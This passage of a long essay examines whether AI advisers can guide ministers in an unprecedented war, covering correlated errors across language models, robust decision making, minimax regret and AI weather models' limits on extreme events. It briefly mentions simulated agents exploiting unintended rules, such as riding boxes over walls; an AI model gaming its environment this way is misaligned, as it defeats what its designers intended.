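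Agreement between models from rival countries is good evidence against deliberate slant. If an American model and a Chinese one both predict that the American fleet would lose, national bias probably isn't the reason. Their agreement is much weaker evidence against a mistake that both models learned from the same books.

### When five advisers count as one and a half

Agreement is evidence only so far as the advisers' errors are independent. Suppose *n* advisers estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

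σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

Averaging *m* independent advisers would give σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the group is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, five models count as five. If the correlation ρ is 0.6, they count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent models, and even a thousand would count as less than 1.7.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The 60% figure can't be used in the formula because it is a rate of agreement, not a correlation. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem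 may get worse as models improve.

Newer work measures the effective number directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined three models' predictions about share prices.

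| Source | Task | Models | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Judging sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | Classifying software | 5 | 0.52 (implied) | 1.6 |
| Spiro | Forecasting events | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | Share prices | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The forecasting figure comes from models of the GPT-4o generation and probably overstates how much they share blind spots, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome. By this measure, two perfect forecasters would have perfectly correlated errors, since they would always give the same probability. Still, the table doesn't support counting three or five models as three or five separate opinions. Kohli estimates that panels of people judging the same sentences are equivalent to four to six independent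 votes.

Buying models from different companies only partly solves the problem of shared errors. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models by reading their internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when the activity was read another way. How often each model was wrong mattered more than its family.

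A more selective approach is to look for the model that differs most from the others. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, searched for the best team of forecasting models on 113 questions. Grok 4 was third best on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the two were nearly interchangeable.

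The best evidence for the consensus check comes from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, used a panel of four models to pick the right answer from 12 attempts by one of them. On 30 competition problems, the panel's pick was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible from those attempts, compared with 36.7% for the most common of the 12 answers. Wrong answers to such problems vary widely, so models seldom make the same mistake. The panel never unanimously chose a wrong answer on the two sets of competition problems, but it did on 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of broad-knowledge questions with up to ten options. A choice between sending the fleet and keeping it in port has only two options, so any two models that get it wrong must give the same wrong answer.

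A majority vote can also reject the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), on 98.4% of questions at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. This is a problem for Hill and Blair, who want to keep strange but brilliant plans from being rejected. Grant's plan, for example, would probably not have passed a check that required Sherman to agree.

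### Why agreement means least in a new situation

A model's error can be divided into a part that it shares with other models, because they learned from the same text, and a part of its own. If the two parts are unrelated and equally large for every model, the correlation between models is

ρ = shared variance / (shared variance + own variance)

On a familiar question, the shared variance might be 4 and the models' own variance 6, so that ρ is 0.4. The shared part stays small because developers can train models on records of how such matters turned out. No such records exist for a war between AI-equipped powers. The models were all trained on much the same novels, war-game reports and essays about one, and if the guesses in those texts are wrong, the models will tend to be wrong together. If the shared variance rises to 24 while the models' own stays at 6, ρ becomes 0.8. Averaging more models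 reduces only the models' own variance.

Nobody has measured this for wars without precedent, because that would require knowing the right answers. Spiro suggests shared training data as one possible cause of similar forecasting errors, along with similar fine-tuning and design, but this is untested. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters' biases varied across topics in much the same way as the models' biases do. This fits the idea that models inherited their biases from human writing, though the comparison covers only five topics.

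The effect on a yes-or-no question can be large. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Gorbett and colleagues give the probability that both are wrong as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The table applies the formula to three illustrative cases, in which both models have the same error rate.

| | Familiar question, independent errors | Familiar question, ρ = 0.6 | New question, ρ = 0.8 |
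|---|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Their answer is wrong when they agree | 6% | 16% | 39% |
| Share of one model's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing | 80% | 32% | 12% |

In the last column, a minister who hears the same answer from both models knows hardly more than if he had asked one.

Agreement among several models deserves more weight when they separately choose a plan that appears in no book than when they all choose a familiar one, such as a naval blockade. Training on the same texts should pull models towards familiar plans, so it is a poor explanation for their agreement on a new one. Before giving it that weight, the staff should check that the models weren't all working from the same false intelligence report.

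### A game has a score

People can test AlphaGo's Move 37 in a way that they can't test any war plan. Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a winner. AlphaGo had learned from millions of games against itself, and anyone who doubts the move today can have a stronger program play on from that position thousands of times. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman contrasts this with economics, where learning the same way would take billions of planets with different economies.

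Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, distinguishes puzzles, which have a right answer, from mysteries, which don't. Identifying an enemy vehicle is a puzzle, so the Army can score a system on it and retrain it when it fails. Predicting what the enemy intends is a mystery, and even a plan that works may have rested on a false pattern in the data. Pfaff would instead ask whether the commander, staff and machines together keep correcting their picture of the situation from one decision to the next. This test suits a long campaign better than a single decision about a second fleet.

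AI systems trained in simulated wars would learn what works under rules people wrote. A plan may look strange because it exploits a mistake in those rules. In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, and some learned to ride on boxes to get over walls, which the designers had not intended.

Even in Go, a strange move can be a mistake. AlphaGo lost its fourth game against Lee after an error at move 79, when it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and amateurs have since beaten much stronger programs. A commander could not have used the program's estimated chance of winning to tell that error from move 37 of the second game, which was unusual but strong.

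### What disagreement can still show

The best reply on behalf of Hill and Blair is to keep checking for disagreement between models but expect much less from consensus. When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, however similar their training was. In the illustrative familiar case, disagreement raises the chance that a given model is wrong from 20% to 50%. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) says that "agreement is weak evidence of correctness", while disagreement is strong evidence that something needs checking. Its example is a faulty software translation that had passed inspection and was discovered only because a second model, which the team was trying out to save money, gave a different result.

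In Kohli's experiment, the panel was right on 90.9% of the questions where all nine models agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) also found that accuracy fell as disagreement between three companies' models grew. Its researchers had first told models to imitate different experts, but this produced little variety, so a minister who asks one model to play both an admiral and a diplomat may get similar advice from each.

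This check is useful in an unprecedented situation because it doesn't need past cases or a known right answer. Gorbett and colleagues add a test that can catch some errors even when the models agree. The staff ask each model separately whether a second fleet would make the enemy more likely to withdraw, and then whether it would make withdrawal less likely. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The test doesn't catch models whose answers are wrong but consistent.

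Kohli's models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 questions, so a rule that calls in a person whenever models disagree would give up most of the speed that Hill and Blair want to keep. Disagreement can also be a false alarm, because two different plans may both be good.

The minister with an hour to decide should use it to find out why the models differ. Suppose one recommends sending the second fleet because it assumes that the enemy's vessels can receive an order to stop within ten seconds, and another advises against it because it assumes ninety seconds. Naval engineers may be able to say which figure is closer. If the models differ over whether the enemy's leaders want a way out, the engineers can't help, and the minister has learned only that he shouldn't rely on either model's answer.

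## The case for plans that hold up across many futures

A minister whose AI advisers disagree about whether the enemy wants a way out can look for a plan that works either way instead of trying to settle the question. He could, for example, offer a ceasefire and keep a fleet a day's sailing away. Defenders of this approach think that when nobody has good grounds for a probability, searching for the right one wastes time and creates false confidence. They would instead use AI to find the futures in which a plan fails.

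### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction behind this view in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. In one of his examples, a champagne producer doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone starting a new kind of business has no such figure.

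The British economists Kay and King apply the idea to modern decisions in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). People knew before 2019 that a pandemic was likely, but nobody knew enough to put a probability on a virus emerging from Wuhan that December. Kay and King think attaching a number to every possible event produces "spurious precision". In BCG Henderson Institute's *Radical Uncertainty with John Kay*, Kay recommends asking "what's going on here?", then building an account of the situation and inviting others to challenge it.

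Kay and King begin with the 2011 American raid on Osama bin Laden. President Obama's advisers gave him very different odds that bin Laden was in the compound in Pakistan, from about 40% to 95% by most accounts, and Obama concluded that the odds were about even. But he could still improve the plan, and at his urging the planners added back-up helicopters in case the team ran into trouble. One of the first two helicopters crash-landed at the compound, and a back-up helped carry the team out. The precaution made sense even without an accurate estimate of the chance of a crash.

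### Running the analysis backward

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the government, has turned this way of thinking into a procedure called robust decision making. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend it for deep uncertainty, when the parties to a decision may not even agree on which model best links actions to consequences. The usual method is to predict the future and then choose the best action for it. They run the analysis "backward", starting with a plan and looking for the conditions under which it fails:

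1. The decision-makers set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test a plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results statistically for the conditions that separate failures from successes.
4. The decision-makers compare the plan with alternatives designed to survive those conditions, and repeat the process until they settle on one.

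The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, used the method to revise a 25-year plan from 2005 that left out climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures that differed in climate, the cost of imported water and how well the agency carried out its projects. In 120 of them, the total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate, which the agency counted as a failure.

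Three of six uncertain factors explained the failures, and only when they occurred together. Rain and snow had to decrease by at least 10%, the share soaking into the ground had to decrease by at least 3%, and climate change had to hurt imported supplies more than expected. Knowing this, the agency could plan for that combination.

RAND next tested a version that kept the plan's early steps but had the agency check every five years whether supply was falling too far behind demand, and act if it was. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose this version with more recycling and more storage of surplus water, which left 25 failures. These results come from a model, not from what the agency later spent. The 120 failures in 200 runs also don't mean a 60% chance of failure, because the futures were meant to cover a range of assumptions, not to show how likely each was. Still,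 most of the improvement came from being ready to change course, which a government can't do after a missile strike.

The method can also show when a confident forecast depends on one doubtful assumption. In 2007 Congress debated, and later renewed, a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the guarantee, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of model runs and found that this assumption was one of the two that mattered most. If Congress paid almost any share of the losses above zero, the conclusion reversed.

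A minister can put the same question to an AI adviser by asking what would have to be true for its recommendation to be wrong. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) also applied the full method to defence planning, for choosing which munitions to stockpile. But people planning a stockpile or a water system have months to build and run a model, and in a crisis they may have only an hour.

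### Striking first or holding

Suppose an AI adviser estimates an 80% chance that a rival is about to attack. The government can strike first or hold. In the illustrative scores below, higher numbers are worse. The last row is an option to consider later.

| | Rival is about to attack | Rival is not about to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strike first | 20 | 100 |
| Hold | 60 | 0 |
| Wait and check | 25 | 5 |

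If the minister accepts the 80%, the expected costs are

strike: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36

hold: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 48

So he should strike. If the probability of attack is *p*, the expected loss is 100 − 80*p* from striking and 60*p* from holding, so he should hold when *p* is below 100/140, or about 71%. An adviser that overstates the danger by ten percentage points would therefore lead him to start a war he should have avoided. If he discounts the adviser's track record because the past cases were only loosely similar, he could easily lower its estimate by more than ten points.

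Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options without estimating how likely each future is. The regret of an option in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss available in that future. If the rival is about to attack, striking has no regret and holding has a regret of 40. If it isn't, striking has a regret of 100 and holding has none. The rule is to choose the option whose worst regret is smallest, so the minister should hold, because the worst regret is 40 for holding and 100 for striking.

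This ignores the adviser's estimate completely, which seems wasteful if the adviser knows anything at all. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who studied how people choose when the odds are unknown, proposed a compromise in 1961. In a simple version of it, the minister gives a share ε (epsilon) of the weight to each option's worst case and the rest to the expected cost:

strike: (1 − ε) × 36 + ε × 100 = 36 + 64ε

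hold: (1 − ε) × 48 + ε × 60 = 48 + 12ε

Holding is the better choice when ε is above 12/52, or about 0.23. A minister who gives the adviser's estimate less than about three-quarters of the weight should therefore hold.

Now suppose that a reconnaissance flight could reveal, before any attack, whether the rival is preparing one, and that waiting for it adds 5 to the minister's loss. If the rival is preparing to attack, the minister strikes and loses 25 in all. If not, he holds and loses 5. The expected loss is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 5 = 21, compared with 36 for striking now and 48 for holding, and the worst regret is only 5. Waiting has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of attack is between 12.5% and 95%, so the minister's staff can agree to send the plane even if they disagree about whether the adviser's 80% should be 60% or 90%.

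Finding out the truth is worth most when the decision is close. At 80%, knowing the truth for free would lower the expected cost from 36 to 16, a saving of 20. The saving rises to about 29 at 71%, where striking and holding are equally good, and falls to 1 at 99%.

Waiting helps because the minister can't undo a strike but can still order one later. Suppose he could jam the rival's radar instead of bombing, at a cost of 20 if an attack was coming and 30 if it wasn't. Jamming would then be better than holding whenever the chance of attack was above 43%. It would also have the smallest maximum regret, and if the chance of attack was 80%, waiting for the plane would reduce the expected cost only from 22 to 21. The minister could therefore be right to jam the radar on the advice of someone he only half trusts, and right to refuse if the same adviser recommended bombing, even if the adviser put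 the chance of attack at 80% in both cases.

### Objections to planning for the worst

Minimax regret can make a government ignore good warnings. With the costs above, a government following the rule would still hold when the chance of attack is 99%, although holding then has an expected cost of 59.4 and striking only 20.8. A rival that knew this could prepare its attack in the open.

Few defenders of robust planning would follow the rule that far. Under Ellsberg's compromise, a minister facing a 99% warning should hold only if he gives nearly half the weight to the worst case. The usual aim of robust decision making is a plan that does acceptably well in most of the futures considered. It doesn't require the minister to minimise the worst outcome, and the plan might include striking if the warnings are strong enough.

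Someone also has to choose which futures to include, which is a harder problem. Suppose an official adds one in which the rival attacks with a far larger force, so that holding leads to a loss of 200 and striking to a loss of 30. The worst regret from holding is now 170, so the rule now selects striking. The minister might leave this future out because it is too unlikely, but then he is relying on a probability again.

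More elaborate models don't avoid the problem. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* examines water planning in the Colorado River Basin and finds that analyses meant to be neutral between futures still make assumptions about how far each factor can vary and whether the factors move together. Those assumptions could change which policies look most robust. Companies can also exploit the freedom to choose assumptions. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, discuss a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies. The methods and assumptions varied so much that companies had room to pick favourable futures.

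Adding a bad option can also change which of the existing options minimax regret favours. Suppose the adviser adds a plan to mine the rival's harbour, which would leave the country 50 better off if the rival was about to attack but 300 worse off if it wasn't. The plan's worst regret is 300, so the minister should reject it. But it also raises the regret from holding to 110 if an attack is coming, because the best possible result is now a gain of 50. The worst regret from striking is still 100, so minimax regret now favours striking. The statistician Herman Chernoff made this criticism of the rule in 1954. The problem matters more with an AI adviser, which can produce thirty options in a minute.

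The best reply is to use the method to find where a decision changes, rather than to decide by rule. Defenders of probabilities are right that a minister who holds is acting as if the chance of attack were below 71%. But judging whether the chance is above or below 71% is much easier than estimating it exactly, and once waiting is possible, he only needs to judge whether it lies between 12.5% and 95%. His staff can also publish the list of futures and show which ones change the answer. Someone still has to judge which futures are plausible, but other people can then challenge that judgement.

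### When waiting is dangerous

The reconnaissance flight in the example is unusually convenient, because it always reports in time and its report is always correct. Suppose instead that an attack, if one is coming, has a chance *q* of coming before the plane reports. The expected loss from waiting is then 21 + 32*q*, which is lower than the 36 for striking as long as *q* is below 47%. If the flight takes aircraft away from air defence, so that an attack during the delay causes a loss of 150 instead of 60, the limit falls to 14%.

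The rival can also make things look calm when they aren't. If the plane's report is wrong with probability *e* in either direction, waiting has an expected loss of 21 + 52*e*, and striking at once is better when *e* is above 29%.

Israel's leaders faced this choice on the morning of October 6, 1973, when they had a warning that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to strike first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, partly because she feared that the United States would not help Israel if it started the war. The attack came that afternoon, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. The United States later flew in large quantities of weapons, which it might not have done if Israel had struck first.

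Businesses face a milder form of the dilemma. Chermack and colleagues describe work by Han Smit and Thras Moraitis on companies that must choose between waiting to keep their options open and investing early to keep rivals out. Smit and Moraitis combine scenarios with game theory to estimate the value of each choice. Their method is better than assuming that a company loses nothing by waiting, but it still needs estimates of how rivals will respond.

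Defenders of robust planning can advise the minister to make waiting safer before the crisis, by spreading out ships, protecting ports and keeping a hotline open. Suppose these measures reduce the loss from being attacked while holding, from 60 to 30. Holding is then better than striking unless the chance of attack is above 91%. At the adviser's estimate of 80%, the expected loss from holding falls from 48 to 24. The measures also help when robot vessels return fire within four seconds and there is no time to check anything.

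### Using language models to find the failures

Many planners already use AI for this kind of work. UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* describes a survey of 167 foresight specialists in 55 countries, 63% of whom reported using AI to develop scenarios. There is much less evidence that using it has improved their plans.

A language model can help set up the problem. In *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 Instant turn plain descriptions of two planning problems into computer models. One was a standard exercise about pollution in a lake, with a published solution ChatGPT might have seen in training. The other, about a wind-power producer, was designed to go against what ChatGPT had likely learned. Both computer models were acceptable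 after a few rounds of human correction. This could save time in a crisis, though someone still has to spot the errors. People also need to help choose the goals. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025) describes a study in which AI suggested workable objectives, but the lists as a whole fell short without human experts.

Generated futures are harder to evaluate because most never happen. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) tested a planning program on past events. The program isn't a language model, and they note that scenarios written by language models often contradict themselves. They gave it data on relations between six countries as of January 1, 2021, and it worked out every combination of wars that could follow from up to five events. Its scenarios put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at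 war, including all three pairs that did go to war by January 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. But the researchers published the program after those wars, so hindsight may have shaped its rules, and an informed person would also have done better than chance. In a separate test on shipping, the scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

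Language models seem better at producing plausible futures than surprising ones. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), workers rated 450 AI-written scenarios about the risks of using AI agents in their jobs. They gave average scores of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 2.96 for originality. The low originality is a drawback for a minister who wants to know what his staff have overlooked, although even an obvious scenario is useful if the staff had no time to consider it.

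Asking a model to look for failures before it writes a plan has the clearest measured benefit. *SIMMER* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 on 100 planning tasks. The checks reduced failures by an average of 1.48 per plan. Irreversible failures fell by about a third, from 0.55 per plan to 0.37, but the true reduction could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.35 per plan. The test also relied on a simulated world where the researchers could tell whether a plan had failed.

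War planners can build simulated worlds too. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which AI writes operational plans and a simulated enemy moves against them in real time, with rules for weapon range, movement and damage. This can expose a plan that works only if the enemy doesn't react, but not a weakness that the simulation leaves out, such as a frightened general refusing to pass on an order.

There is less evidence on how such tools affect the people who use them. Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, compared traditional and AI-assisted scenario workshops with 32 managers at three Taiwanese firms, but the reported benefits are the managers' own impressions. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, from the Australian university QUT, advertises a 60% cut in the cost of this kind of planning, but a lower cost is weak evidence of quality. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites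 earlier experiments that are more useful for the minister. In those experiments, people over-relied on AI less often when they saw reasons why it might be wrong than when they saw reasons supporting its answer.

Even when planners have a good scenario, they have to persuade the people in charge. Chermack and colleagues recount how planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote scenarios in the mid-2000s in which private companies played a larger part in spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. They rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006 and wrote their own, which kept the centre's traditional role. Some of the planners' ideas later took hold, and the centre formed partnerships with industry. In 2020 a SpaceX capsule carried two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station.

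## Whether AI systems stay accurate outside their training data

Planners who test a plan against many futures don't need an AI adviser to be very accurate, because a suggested future can be useful even if nobody knows how likely it is. The other views depend much more on how far an AI system's accuracy drops when a case is unlike its training data. People who judge a system by its track record need to know this to decide how heavily to discount its past answers. The argument for human judgement depends on the machine's errors growing faster than a person's. Hill and Blair want commanders to act on plans they can't understand, which makes sense only if the drop in accuracy is small. People who reason from causes need to know whether a system has learned how the parts of a situation work, since it could then handle a new arrangement of them.

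Weather forecasting offers the best evidence, because instruments record what happened after each forecast and AI can be compared with physics-based models, which solve equations for the movement of air. AI models, which became competitive around 2022, instead learn from past weather, usually the years from 1979 onwards in ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere. AI is now usually more accurate on everyday weather. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the main physics-based model of ECMWF, the European weather centre, on 90% of 1,380 measures.

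### Four kinds of novelty

An event can be new in several ways, and a system that copes with one may fail at another.

| Kind of novelty | In weather | In a war |
|---|---|---|
| New combination of familiar parts | Wind and humidity, each high but seen before, together bring a desert more moisture than ever | Two known types of robot vessel meet, both set to return fire |
| Familiar event in a new place | A kind of rainstorm common elsewhere reaches Dubai | A blockade method from one sea turns up in another |
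| Event stronger than any in the data | A Category 5 cyclone, for a model trained only on weaker ones | An exchange of fire many times faster than any on record |
| Changed rules | None, since the laws of physics stay the same | Vessels fire again before a ceasefire order can reach them |

A war between AI-equipped powers could be new in all four ways at once. Weather can tell us about the first three.

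### Storms left out of the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the AI weather model FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than those it learned from. They retrained it on altered versions of the historical weather record. One version left out every moment with a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above, which removed a quarter of the data. Another left out a random quarter but kept the strong storms, to check whether a shorter record alone would make forecasts worse. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

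The models that had strong storms in their training data forecast new ones fairly well, though they slightly underestimated their strength. The model trained without strong storms failed to forecast the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Lee in 2023. Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, but the model forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover to about Category 3. When the researchers started it from a storm already beyond its training range, it forecast that the storm would weaken back into that range. Its output gave no indication that these forecasts were wrong.

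The same model was about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest cyclones. Two advisers could likewise have identical track records on thousands of everyday questions, even though only one of them might be useful in a crisis. Discounting those questions for being unlike the crisis doesn't help, because it lowers both advisers' scores by the same amount.

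The researchers also removed strong storms from only one ocean, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These models did much better on Category 5 storms in that ocean, and for 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms the model was about as good as one trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics didn't help, although they had stayed in the training data throughout and many have equally low pressure at the centre. They draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about one kind of storm to a new place, but it couldn't extrapolate from weak storms of that kind to strong ones.

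FourCastNet is an early model. Sun and colleagues didn't test newer ones, but they expect the same limit because newer models learn in much the same way. Training each of their 25 versions of FourCastNet already took about a week on four powerful chips.

AI weather models can sometimes forecast more extreme rainfall than their training data contains for an area. On April 16, 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. Averaged over an area 100 km across, the heaviest 12 hours brought 60 mm, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* that GraphCast had forecast 55 mm five days ahead. FuXi, a Chinese AI model, predicted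 the timing correctly but forecast less than 33 mm until much closer to the event.

GraphCast's training data included storms of the same type that had dropped as much rain or more in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, so its forecast for Dubai may not have gone beyond that data. The researchers call learning from such storms "translocation", as opposed to extrapolation from weaker ones. Their evidence that GraphCast did this is indirect. They showed that its forecast for Dubai draws on conditions across much of the globe, but they didn't have the resources to retrain it without the other storms.

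The five heaviest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023 each brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm for them, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. So a model's accuracy can fall even when a case is within the range of its training data, if similar cases are rare. The forecasts were too low partly because these models blur small, intense features.

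### Record heat and the trouble with a single number

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to find that AI fails on unprecedented weather. It covers every case in 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke a location's record for that month, including 162,751 cases for heat alone. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast these records more accurately than GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather at almost every forecast range, though most of the AI models did better on weather overall. The further the weather exceeded the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it. They also tended to be wrong on the same records, so comparing their forecasts would often have missed the error.

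Two groups replied in October 2026 that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in question give one number, and their developers train them to make the squared error as small as possible. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 38°C tomorrow and a 20% chance of 44°C, and the record is 41°C. The expected squared error of a forecast *f* is

0.8(*f* − 38)² + 0.2(*f* − 44)²

which is smallest at the average, 0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 44 = 39.2°C. If 44°C then occurs, the forecast is 4.8 degrees too low and gives no hint of a record, even though the odds behind it were exactly right. A model that always said 44°C would look perfect on record days and be 6 degrees out on the rest. Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell therefore favours models that exaggerate. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also compared the models on occasions when the forecast itself was for a record. The physics-based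 model still won.

A better comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Google's AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. The gap was smaller when temperatures were measured at weather stations, with about 62% for the physics-based ensemble and 51% for the AI ones. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to the AI level, but that ensemble still did worse on more complete scores.

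Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also found that AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on record heat and cold, with mixed results for wind. But much of the gain on heat came from fewer false alarms. For one Google model, forecasting two days ahead, about 99% of the improvement came from occasions when no record was broken. On the 28 occasions when heat went furthest past the old record, its forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. The physics-based ensemble had an advantage on those occasions because it forecast such heat about eight times too often. Fewer false alarms are useful, but a government mainly worried about missing a disaster would want to know how much of the improvement came from them.

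The choice of scoring method explains much of the remaining difference in results. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) concludes that the physics-based and AI models contain similar amounts of information about extremes and differ mostly in calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same kind of statistical correction to each model and finds GraphCast and FuXi more informative than the physics-based model in most settings.

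An AI model can forecast a cyclone's path well but its peak winds poorly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested Google's FGN, one of the models in the heat studies, on 41 storms from 2025. FGN predicted the positions of about 90% of the storms more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble did, but it underestimated their peak winds, and its range of forecasts had calibration errors. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are common in the training data, while extreme winds near the centre are rare.

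These results conflict less than their titles suggest. A local heat record is often a familiar event in a new place, since a temperature unheard of in London is normal in Madrid. The October studies tested this kind of novelty, and modern AI ensembles handle it well. Neither study repeated the experiment of removing every strong event worldwide, and Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out a limit on extrapolation. The review by Messori and colleagues still rates physics-based models higher on intensity and on records, but it left out work not yet published in journals, including the October studies. The safest reading is that AI forecasts are good when something similar has happened somewhere, but tend to underestimate the strongest events.

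Forecasters who find that a model's predicted peak winds are regularly 15% too low can raise its next forecast accordingly. A minister who suspects that an AI adviser underestimates escalation can't work out a similar correction, because there are no measured outcomes to compare its predictions with.

The physics-based models are not proof that causal reasoning avoids these problems, since the ensemble missed many heat records. But their equations apply in the same way above the old record as below it, and nobody has comparable equations for a war.

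Outside its training range, an AI system can be more useful for generating scenarios than for forecasting. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a rainfall generator for southeast Texas without the most extreme storms, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the first hours of a missing storm and told to produce an extreme one, it generated storms more extreme than any in its training data. For a typical missing storm, about a third of the generated versions came close to it in both length and peak rainfall. However, the generator produced too much rain. Its middle estimate for 24 hours of Harvey over part of Houston was 268 mm, against 168 mm in the reference data. An engineer could use these storms to look for weak points in a drainage system, but not to estimate how often it will flood.

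### Answers that something else can check

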